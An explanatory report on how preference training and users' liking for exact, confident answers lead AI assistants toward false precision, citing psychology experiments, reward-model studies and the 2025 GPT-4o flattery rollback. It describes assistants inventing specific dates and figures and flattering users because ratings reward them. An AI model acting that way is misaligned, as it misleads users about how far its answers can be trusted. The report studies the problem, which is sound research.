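# How user demand for specific answers pushes AI assistants toward false precision

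## What false precision is, and how an assistant learns from ratings

False precision means stating an answer more exactly than the evidence supports. Both people and AI assistants do this. Suppose a user asks an assistant what year a small town's courthouse was finished, and the assistant's training text contained only scattered hints. The assistant might reply "1927," or it might reply "Probably the 1920s, and almost certainly the twentieth century, but I can't pin down the year." The first reply is falsely precise, because the assistant had only weak grounds for picking 1927 over 1924 or 1931, and the user can't tell that from the reply. It still looks better than the second because it gives the year the user asked for.

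The way developers train assistants may make the problem worse. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgements about which of two replies is better. If those judgements favour detailed replies, the model can learn to supply detail it has no grounds for (*fabricated specificity*). Weather forecasters had a related problem for decades, and how they dealt with it is a useful comparison. A single computer simulation of the weather gives one temperature for each place and hour, however uncertain the weather is.

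### Specific, confident and true

People easily confuse how specific an answer is, how confident it sounds, and whether it is true. Specificity, or *grain*, is how finely an answer picks out one possibility among many. An exact year, for example, has a finer grain than a decade. *Expressed confidence* is how sure an answer sounds, as conveyed by words like "definitely" and "possibly" or by percentages.

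The courthouse example shows that confidence and precision can vary separately. "Definitely the twentieth century" is confident but coarse, and it is a fine answer if the evidence for the century is good. "1927, but that's a guess, with about one chance in five of being right" is as specific as the user asked for, and it is honest because the user can see from the odds how much to rely on the year. A bare "1927" is just as specific but gives no indication of confidence, which makes it falsely precise. It is falsely precise even if workers did finish the courthouse in 1927, because a lucky guess does not improve the evidence the model had when it answered.

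In December 2023, Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born (*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, 2024). Its replies included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The correct date is December 1, 1958, so only the year was right. When replies agree on the year but not the month and day, the model probably has a sound basis only for the year, and giving a full date misleads the user even without a word like "certainly". Matching replies don't prove that a date is well founded, however, because a model may produce the same unfounded date each time.

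An unsure assistant can change how confident it sounds or how specific its answer is. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme give the example of a model that is asked for the largest US city and whose best guess is Los Angeles. (New York has more people, and Sitka, Alaska, covers more land.) The model can hedge with "possibly Los Angeles" or attach a number, "60% Los Angeles". Both change the expressed confidence but not the grain. It can also give a coarser answer, "a coastal city", which is true and needs no hedge. Or it can abstain, which means declining to answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is equivalent to naming every possible answer, which makes abstention the coarsest grain.

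*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers prove right. Someone who gives many ranges with 98% confidence in each is well calibrated if 98% of them contain the true value. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) recounts a classic experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which 42% of such ranges missed. However, calibration is a poor check on the courthouse problem. A bare "1927" has no stated confidence to compare with the record of right and wrong answers. An assistant could also be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless if it dated every building only to a century and said it was 95% sure.

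### The price of being exact

In the courthouse example, using invented numbers, the model has a 20% chance of being right if it names an exact year, 60% if it names a decade, and 95% if it names a century. Moving from the year to the decade triples the chance of being right but leaves the user with ten possible years instead of one.

The best grain depends on how much a coarse answer is worth to the user. Yona and colleagues propose a way of scoring answers that makes this explicit. A correct answer at the finest grain scores one point, each coarser step multiplies the score by a fixed fraction *w*, and a wrong answer scores zero. On average, the exact year then scores 0.20, the decade 0.60 × *w*, and the century 0.95 × *w* × *w*. The century is best if *w* is above about 0.63, and the decade is best if *w* is between one third and 0.63. If *w* is below one third, the exact year is best,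 even though it is wrong four times in five.

So the right level of precision depends on how the person will use the answer. A pub quiz contestant who gets no credit for the decade and loses nothing by guessing wrong should want the year. A historian sorting buildings by period may be happy with the decade. But wanting an exact year, however strongly, does not make the evidence for 1927 any better. The best guess serves the quiz contestant well, provided the reply marks it as a guess.

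The conflict between saying enough and saying only what one has grounds for is much older than language models. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) argued that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. Two of these are to be as informative as the exchange requires (quantity) and not to say things without adequate evidence (quality). Grice noted that the two can clash. In his example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them, who hopes to visit a friend on the way, asks where the friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is less than the first person needs. The first person infers that the other doesn't know the town and couldn't have said more without going beyond the evidence.

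An unqualified "1927" misleads for the same reason. A listener who assumes that speakers have evidence for what they say will take an exact year as a sign that the evidence is good enough to identify the year.

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, proposed that when people estimate an uncertain quantity, the graininess of the estimate (how precise or coarse it is) reflects a compromise between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference, and their rankings fitted a model that adds accuracy and informativeness together. In one study, 90% preferred a narrow range that missed the truth to a very wide one that contained it.

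Their measure of accuracy is useful for studying false precision because it scales an error by the precision the speaker claimed. It divides the distance between the true value and the middle of the range by the width of the range. The United Nations had 159 members in 1987. An estimate of "120 to 140" is off by 29, or about 1.5 times the width of its range. An estimate of "130 to 132" is off by slightly less, 28, but that is 14 times the width of its range. By this measure the second estimate is far less accurate, entirely because its range is narrower.

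People do give more precise answers when they know more. In their later paper, Yaniv and Foster gave 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions and let them choose a scale for each answer, which for dates ran from very long periods down to a single year. The students would have been right 5% of the time if they had always used the finest scale, and 67% of the time if they had always used the second-coarsest. Because they chose finer scales where they knew more, their actual hit rate stayed between 37% and 56% on every scale except the coarsest, which covered all possible answers. This is a sensible way to choose, though it still left them wrong about half the time.

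Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, examined a simple rule that could produce such behaviour: give the most precise answer that you think has at least, say, an 80% chance of being right. For the courthouse, this rule yields "the twentieth century", which is safe but will probably annoy the person who asked. They found that when people know too little to be both reasonably sure and reasonably informative, they often break the rule and give a more precise answer than their confidence warrants, although a "don't know" option lets them avoid this. Human writing presumably contains many such answers, so a language model may learn to give them before anyone rates its replies.

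### How ratings train an assistant

Preference training teaches a model from judgements of which of two answers is better. Most developers call it RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first teach the model to answer questions, since a model trained only to predict web text may continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. They then collect preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they use the second model to train the assistant.

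In the courthouse example, the assistant produces two replies, one giving 1927 and one giving the 1920s, and a rater picks the better one. Some developers let raters mark how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but they commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. A reply that wins narrowly then counts as much as one that wins easily. The rater can see at once which reply is more specific, but would have to do research to find out which is right. Yaniv and Foster observed a similar imbalance among human forecasters, whose listeners reward informativeness when they hear the forecast but can reward accuracy only once the outcome is known.

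To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each reply a score and sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where a and b are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. Dividing top and bottom by exp(a) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)), so only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of one point means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of two points means 88%. The formula also works backwards: if 73 raters in 100 choose the reply with the exact year, its score should sit one point above the other's.

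Raters can compare only a tiny share of an assistant's possible replies. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for any reply. For each pair in the data, the penalty is −log P(chosen over rejected), and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the rater's choice one point above the rejected reply, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. After enough pairs, the reward model can score replies that no rater has seen, though its scores may also reflect features that merely tended to accompany winning replies.

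Those scores then train the assistant itself. Researchers call the assistant at this stage the *policy*, and treat it as a distribution over possible answers. The policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, pushing its score as high as possible can spoil the assistant. Developers guard against this with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises

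average score − β × drift

Here drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose the starting model gives the decade 75% of the time and an exact year 25% of the time, and never gives any other reply. Suppose also that the reward model scores an exact year one point higher. With β at 1, the share of exact years rises to 48%. With β at 0.5 it rises to 71%, and with β at 0.1 to almost 100%. The evidence about the courthouse doesn't change, and an exact year is still right only one time in five.

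Developers approximate this solution with one of several algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes answers more likely if they score above a learned estimate of the expected score, and limits the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the learned estimate and compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the assistant on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

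OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model behind the classic recipe for preference training, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model. By late 2026, preference training is one part of a longer process with many more stages at leading developers. AI models make many of the comparisons that people used to make, and a growing share of training directly rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The formulas of preference training have no term for whether an answer is true, so truth counts only as far as raters notice and prefer it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often incorrect and only better than the alternative, and that in some pairs both answers are wrong.

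## Why people ask for specific answers and when they reward them

If preference training rewards whatever raters prefer, it matters what people prefer when they can't check an answer. Psychologists studied this with human advisers well before chatbots existed. In their experiments, people often favour precise answers and confident advisers, but they accept uncertainty, sometimes gladly, when the adviser expresses it in the right way.

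### What people want a number for

People often ask for an estimate because they have to make a decision, and many decisions require a single number. Yaniv and Foster mention planning a trip, selling a used car and choosing a mortgage. The seller has to set one price for the car, so hearing that it is worth "somewhere between £3,000 and £7,000" helps only a little.

A person who must choose one number to make a decision can still benefit from getting a range from an adviser. Suppose a guest is driving to a wedding. One friend says the drive takes 4 to 5 hours, and another says 3 to 6. Both ranges centre on four and a half hours. If every time within a range is equally likely, and the guest minds an hour of lateness four times as much as an hour of waiting around, the guest should allow enough time to be punctual in 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of cases. That means 4.8 hours if the narrow range is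 right and 5.4 hours if the wide one is. Someone who allowed four and a half hours would be late half the time. So the width of the range affects when to leave, even though the guest must pick a single departure time. Most people who ask how long a drive takes would rather someone else did this calculation.

People also treat precision as a sign of knowledge, which is often reasonable with human advisers. In Yaniv and Foster's general-knowledge tests, the correlation between the width of a person's answers and the size of their errors averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers asked for the answers. Some of this may come from the questions themselves, since a guess at the height of Everest in feet can miss by more than a guess at the number of UN members. At most 5.5% of answers missed by more than ten times their own width. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that the number of significant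 figures in an estimate is related to its accuracy and carries information missing from people's explicit confidence ratings.

Precision is a better guide to which questions are easy than to which advisers are good. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* reports five experiments in which people who gave narrower ranges captured the truth less often than people who gave wider ones. When the researchers compared questions instead of people, narrower ranges captured the truth more often. A user who puts the same question to two assistants and trusts the more exact reply is therefore using precision to judge advisers, the purpose for which it is less reliable. And if an assistant gives an exact year for every building, whether or not it has good evidence, the user can't tell from the exactness which dates to trust.

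A range can also look like evasion. When a range is very wide, a listener can't easily tell whether the evidence is thin, the adviser is being overcautious, or the adviser hasn't bothered to think. Yaniv and Foster give the example of a forecast that inflation next year will be "2–20%". The forecast will probably be correct, but few people would appreciate it.

Unfortunately, an honest range can be about that wide. In one experiment, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. Only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the median person would have had to make every range 17 times as wide, which would turn a decade into 170 years. That figure depends heavily on each person's worst answers, so many of the ranges needed much less widening. Still, the ranges were not significantly wider than those of another group, who had been told to answer as if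 a friend had asked in casual conversation. People seem to keep trying to be informative even when told to be safe.

### Experiments in which precision pays

Yaniv and Foster gave people two estimates of the number of UN members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them that the correct answer was 159. Ninety percent preferred the narrow range, even though they knew it was wrong.

Respondents could reasonably conclude that whoever said "140–150" knew more about the United Nations than whoever said "50–300". The middle of the narrow range, 145, is slightly closer to the truth than the middle of the wide one, 175, and a newspaper reader would learn little from "50–300". The result shows that people will accept a range that narrowly misses the truth over one so wide that it is nearly useless. It doesn't show whether they would also prefer a bare "146" to a sensible range such as "140–170",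 which is closer to the choice that a rater of AI answers faces.

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) studied a subtler kind of precision, the number of digits in a single figure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes their first experiment, in which volunteers judged answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers had decimals, such as 20.85 miles, and others were whole numbers, such as 21 miles. Volunteers thought the people who gave more digits were more confident, although nobody had said anything about confidence.

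The second experiment tested whether this affects whom people listen to. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 people played a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, guessing the prices of items after hearing suggestions from an audience. Some suggestions were round numbers, like $60, and others were more precise, like $63. When players chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had given more precise prices.

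A player who picks the $63 adviser may be choosing sensibly, because someone who knows the price is more likely to give an exact figure than someone who is guessing. The preference becomes a problem when an adviser can add digits without having more information. A language model can write "$63" as easily as "about $60", however little information it has about the item. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision may not add to credibility if the listener thinks it is unwarranted, which gives people some defence. Most people would dismiss a forecast of the world's population in 2100 that was exact to the last person, but they wouldn't be suspicious of an exact year for the completion of a courthouse, because somebody could easily know it.

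Advisers also respond to what their clients reward. In Radzevick and Moore (2011), *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, advisers tried to sell their advice. In one study they competed with other sellers, and in another the researchers paired each adviser with a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both studies, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, and a third study found the same effect when some advisers were better than others.

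Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* quotes a 2009 New Scientist report on what appears to be the same research. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before paying, buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers only had to decide whether to buy from a single adviser. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

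The advisers in this game exaggerated without being told to, because they could see which advisers were making sales. Some human advisers may also exaggerate deliberately, which Van Zant (2021) calls strategic overconfidence. A language model can come to exaggerate without any such intention if its training rewards more exact answers.

### What happens when people can check

Buyers in the weight-guessing game got some feedback, but they had to balance it against a display of confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) separated confidence from accuracy more carefully in *Cheap talk and credibility*. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants spread their bets over ten-pound bands, received advice, and could then revise their bets. An adviser might be 65% confident that a person weighed between 90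 and 99 pounds.

The advisers were fictional, so the researchers could set their confidence and accuracy. Some averaged 95% confidence and others 30%. For the first five photographs, some advisers were always right and others were always off by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight each time. Under these conditions, confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

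In a second study, the researchers withheld information about the advisers' accuracy or made participants pay for it. Confident advisers then swayed participants whether or not the advisers were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying that adviser's record.

How easily users can check an answer probably explains when they will reward false precision better than a general liking for exact numbers does. A programmer who runs an assistant's code soon finds out whether it works. Someone who asks for a date in a courthouse's history would have to find a local archive to check the answer, and a confident "1927" gives them little reason to try.

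*Boundary effect* (2018) suggests that a wide range may seem less informative when a forecaster issues it but better once people know the truth, because it can account for many outcomes. The UN experiment doesn't fit this idea well, since respondents knew the answer and still rejected the wide range. Perhaps people judge a range more favorably in hindsight only if it was narrow enough to be useful.

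### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) provides some of the best evidence against the view that people simply dislike uncertainty. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Many of the forecasts were about sports games played that day, with advice that came from betting markets and was always good. The researchers varied whether the adviser seemed sure and, separately, whether the advice left the outcome open. The example wordings below come from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

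| Advice | What it conveys | How participants judged it |
|---|---|---|
| "The Chicago Cubs will win this game" | Sure adviser, certain outcome | The standard for comparison |
| The same forecast, after "I am not sure, but I think" | Unsure adviser | Worse |
| "There is a 57 percent chance" that the Cubs will win | Sure adviser, uncertain outcome | As good or better |
| The Cubs "are more likely to win" | Sure adviser, uncertain outcome | As good or better |
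| Two basketball teams will score "between 197 and 217 points" | Sure adviser, range of outcomes | As good or better |
| A confident forecast with "probably" added | Mixed | Worse |

An adviser who gives the Cubs a 57% chance of winning is admitting to a great deal of uncertainty about the game, since 57% is not much better than a coin toss. The adviser still sounds sure of the odds, and it takes some knowledge of baseball to give them. If the adviser says only "I am not sure", the listener can't tell whether the teams are evenly matched or the adviser hasn't followed the season. The listener also gets no idea of how likely the Cubs are to win. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers gain from sounding confident but not from "communicating false certainty".

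Their ranges were also much narrower than the one in the UN experiment. "Between 197 and 217 points" extends about 5% either side of its midpoint, whereas "50–300" members extends about 71%. People may well welcome a range that rules out most of what they thought possible and reject one that rules out almost nothing.

People may not follow advice they rate highly, so the two researchers later tested what people do when money is at stake. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, including ten studies on sports, one on deaths from Covid-19 and one on the preferences of other survey respondents. Participants made a prediction, saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, and in most studies chose whether that guess or their own prediction would determine their bonus. For a football game, some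 participants learned only that the model's best prediction was 45 total points, while others also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

In all but one study, the range made people more likely to choose the adviser's forecast, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This pattern held for good and bad advice, for 75% and 95% ranges, and whether or not people knew the adviser's past performance. The results suggest that adding a range rarely hurts and sometimes helps. Gaertig and Simmons think a range might help because an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may not seem credible, and because a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. For example, someone who predicted 80 points can see that this is very unlikely according to the model.

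These results don't settle how an assistant should answer the courthouse question. Everyone in the 2023 studies received a best guess, and the experiments tested adding a range to it, not replacing it with one. They therefore support an answer like "my best guess is 1927, and there is a 75% chance that it was between 1922 and 1932" more directly than they support "the 1920s".

A forecast also differs from a question of settled fact. An adviser loses no credibility by giving odds on tonight's game, because nobody knows the score yet. But an assistant that gives a range for when the courthouse was finished reveals that it doesn't know something other people do. Most of the evidence that people reward precision comes from settled facts, such as distances, prices and body weights, while most of the evidence that expressing uncertainty is harmless comes from future events. This difference might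 explain much of the disagreement, although the 2023 survey-preference study is a partial exception. Testing this explanation properly would take an experiment that asks both kinds of question under the same conditions.

The two markets for advice also gave people different information. In the weight-guessing game, buyers could see how confident the advisers were but had to pay to see their answers, so low confidence probably looked like a lack of skill. In the choice between sports advisers, people could read the advice itself and see that it was informative.

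### From human advisers to chatbots

Users of AI assistants usually see a fluent explanation and have to judge for themselves how far to trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. The researchers used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and recruited 301 people online. Some questions were multiple-choice, like those in school and professional exams, and others were short-answer trivia.

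The researchers first measured the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation, without seeing these probabilities, and then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In one illustration from the researchers, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

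When people saw the models' default explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. It is hard to say how large this error would be with current assistants, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People who expected the models to be as accurate as an assistant is on everyday questions would have trusted these answers too much.

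In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A long explanation can be vague, but length and specificity both give readers more material that looks like knowledge, and most participants lacked the expertise to check it.

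When explicit statements of confidence matched the model's own confidence, readers judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording for low confidence was "I am not sure the answer is A" (UC Irvine, 2025), which is almost exactly the phrase that made human advisers less popular in the sports experiments. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the answer was to be right, not whether they liked it. If users judge assistants as they judge human advisers, the wording that helps them most could also lower the assistant's ratings.

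Good writing can also make up for wrong answers in users' ratings. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a 2026 experiment in which the university's communication scientists compared an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly. Since the systems differed in both style and correctness, this suggests that users valued eloquence about as much as accuracy in this comparison, not that they were indifferent to accuracy. A developer who saw only the ratings would have had no reason to prefer the accurate system.

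A conversational manner has a similar effect. Liao and Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot is, the more people trust it, even when it shares misinformation. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Sundar explains that the information is "hyper-specific to your particular question" and so seems tailored to the user. A search engine might return a page about the town's history that never mentions the courthouse, but a chatbot replies to the question the user asked, so the user can easily assume that it has information about that courthouse.

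An assistant's specific answers can strongly affect people's own judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. As the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reports in *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026), people who received wrong AI advice gave correct answers only a third as often and were more than twice as confident. The assistant's definite answers seem to have replaced vague memories that were more often right.

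### Would users leave an honest assistant?

These preferences put commercial pressure on developers. OpenAI researchers have proposed that models no longer be rewarded for guessing. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, responded in The Conversation in September 2025 that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave ChatGPT if it answered even 30% of queries with "I don't know". Measuring uncertainty well also takes extra computation, which is easier to justify in medicine or finance than in a cheap consumer product.

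Others put more of the blame on developers' priorities. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) argues that AI makers could do more to limit invented answers but put speed and scale first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* also blames competition for the delay in fixing the problem, but expects an assistant that reliably told the truth or admitted ignorance to be extremely valuable. Its value may depend on the user. A lawyer who has to check every citation would save hours with such an assistant, while someone settling a pub argument about when something happened may just want a specific year.

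Xing's evidence about behaviour comes from an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City. Users engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with displays of confident readings, even when the confident readings later proved inaccurate. The project observed real users, but it is only one project, and a flag on a sensor reading is rather different from a conversation. The 30% figure for ChatGPT is a supposition, and there seems to be no public data on how many users leave an assistant because it admits ignorance. A company could measure this by randomly giving some users more candid answers and comparing how many still used the product months later.

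The argument is also strongest against flat refusals, and an assistant can be honest in other ways, such as giving its best guess with a range. People in the 2023 advice experiments were at least as willing to follow a guess with a range as the guess alone. But assistants compete for users much as the advisers in the weight-guessing game competed for buyers. If one company's assistant answers "1927" and another's answers "probably the 1920s", a user who can't check may well prefer the first company's product. A developer who expects this has a reason not to be the first to make its assistant's answers less specific.

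Chatbots let users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shows companies some user preferences directly. These ratings help companies find replies that annoyed people or that people knew were wrong. But they come only from users who choose to rate, usually soon after reading and often before they could have learned whether the answer was true. The ratings also don't show what the user liked. A thumbs-up for "1927" could reflect its exactness, its brevity or the user's relief at getting an answer. Even with millions of ratings, a developer could not tell well-founded dates from invented ones without checking the dates separately.

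In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

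The ratings had helped cause a problem that could not be seen in them. Flattery is at least easy to spot, and users soon shared absurd examples online. A plausible but wrong year for a courthouse is harder to notice, so the person who receives it has nothing to share.

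## How preference training turns that liking into invented detail

Developers collect ratings from users and also pay people to compare replies. These paid raters have written instructions and some time to check facts, so they could catch an invented date that an ordinary user would miss. If they miss it too, the mistake can spread to the reward model and then to the assistant. Researchers have tested each of these steps, though mostly in separate experiments and on different models.

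### What paid raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how many mistakes paid raters notice. They had five language models, including Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told the models to write some replies authoritatively, as if they knew the topic very well, and others cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, then marked errors in the replies and were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 replies themselves.

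| Style of reply | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive replies, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about 57% of the errors in cautious replies, 21% in ordinary ones and only 9% in assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked only about 60 replies in each style and, as they acknowledge, were not strictly unbiased judges. But chance can't easily explain the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% error rate for assertive replies and the researchers' 24.6%. The cautious replies also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

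Other crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each reply from 1 to 5, and a third group scored how assertive it was. The two scores correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since good replies may come across as more assertive. The question's wording makes this more likely, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" each reply was, and people tend to find good replies persuasive.

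The added instructions give better evidence of cause and effect. Telling the models to be assertive raised the quality scores slightly, and telling them to be cautious produced the lowest-rated replies. But some of the cautious replies deserved low scores. When the researchers asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model told to be cautious said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead. Raters could reasonably mark that reply down for being useless, regardless of its caution.

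In an earlier part of the study, the researchers estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered a reply's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Part of this difference may come from the measurement, because refusals are easy to spot, while crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors and evidently missed many of them. That would make factual errors seem to matter less to the score than they did. The effect on training is much the same, though, because raters can't mark a reply down for an error they don't notice, but they will notice if the assistant doesn't answer the question.

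Raters also had trouble judging facts separately from a reply's other qualities. The researchers included some replies that the same model had written to a different request. These replies were irrelevant, but their claims were no less true. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, which suggests that a bad overall impression affected how they judged the facts. Conversely, a good impression may make people less suspicious of an exact date in a fluent, well-organised reply.

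### Doubt costs more than certainty gains

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for expressions of certainty and doubt in the chosen and rejected replies from four preference datasets used to train a widely available reward model. If raters simply liked confidence, the chosen replies would be full of phrases like "I'm certain".

Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected replies and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements 9% more often than emphatically certain ones, and they chose doubtful ones least often.

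These differences are small, and dislike of doubt may not explain all of them. A model is more likely to write "I'm not sure" when it has little information about the subject, and such replies are often worse in other ways. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers have to change it and keep the rest of the reply the same.

A mild dislike of doubt could still do a lot of harm, because people trust a plain statement about as much as an emphatic one. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people obscure questions about capital cities and showed them only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Participants decided whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, they chose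 to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

So users would probably trust a bare "1927" for the courthouse as much as "I'm certain it was 1927". If training only removes phrases like "that's a guess", users will take the guesses for knowledge, even if the assistant never learns to claim certainty.

### What reward models learn from these choices

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models with pairs of identical answers. They added a random high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other, so only the confidence score could explain a difference in reward.

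The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even for answers that had lost the original comparison, where confidence was less justified. When the researchers gave the winning answer a low confidence score and the losing answer a high one, the reward models scored the losing answer higher much more often than before. The bias was weaker, but still present, when the researchers left out the instruction to give a confidence score.

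In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) expressed uncertainty in ordinary words rather than with labels like "Confidence: 2", which people rarely see at the end of a chatbot's reply. They tested four recent reward models that scored at or near the top of a leading benchmark, and one from 2023 that Zhou and colleagues had also examined. The questions had known answers and covered school mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and reasoning. Some replies gave the answer directly, while others began, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

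A good reward model should score a correct answer higher without a hedge and a wrong answer higher with one, but the reward models mostly scored the direct version higher in both cases. The researchers tested five models on four sets of questions, and in 19 of the 20 combinations the direct wrong answer usually scored higher than the same answer with a hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the benchmark at the time, scored the hedged wrong answer higher on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions and 10% of the reasoning questions.

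The models often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Hedging only the correct answer lowered the share of comparisons it won by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the older model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the four recent ones. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only about a quarter of the time.

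Fein and colleagues found that the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B usually preferred a direct version of the correct answer to a hedged one, even on questions it found difficult, where hedging is most appropriate. When it failed to rank the correct answer above the wrong one, it still preferred the direct version in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the set of questions. When it ranked the correct answer higher, the figure was 93% to 100%.

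At least one reward model was somewhat sensitive to correctness, however. In another test, the researchers labelled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label earned the highest reward. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the confidence level of that label had a correlation of 0.35 with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. For the 2023 model, the correlation was about zero.

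Raters often disagree about hedges, yet reward models almost always penalise them, partly because of how reward models work. Suppose raters choose the unhedged reply 54 times in 100. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of 0.16 points. A reward model that applies this gap to every pair will rank the unhedged reply first every time, even though 46 raters in 100 would have chosen the other one. This can't be the whole explanation, because wrong answers scored above correct ones in the experiment, and a gap that small would seldom be enough to cause that.

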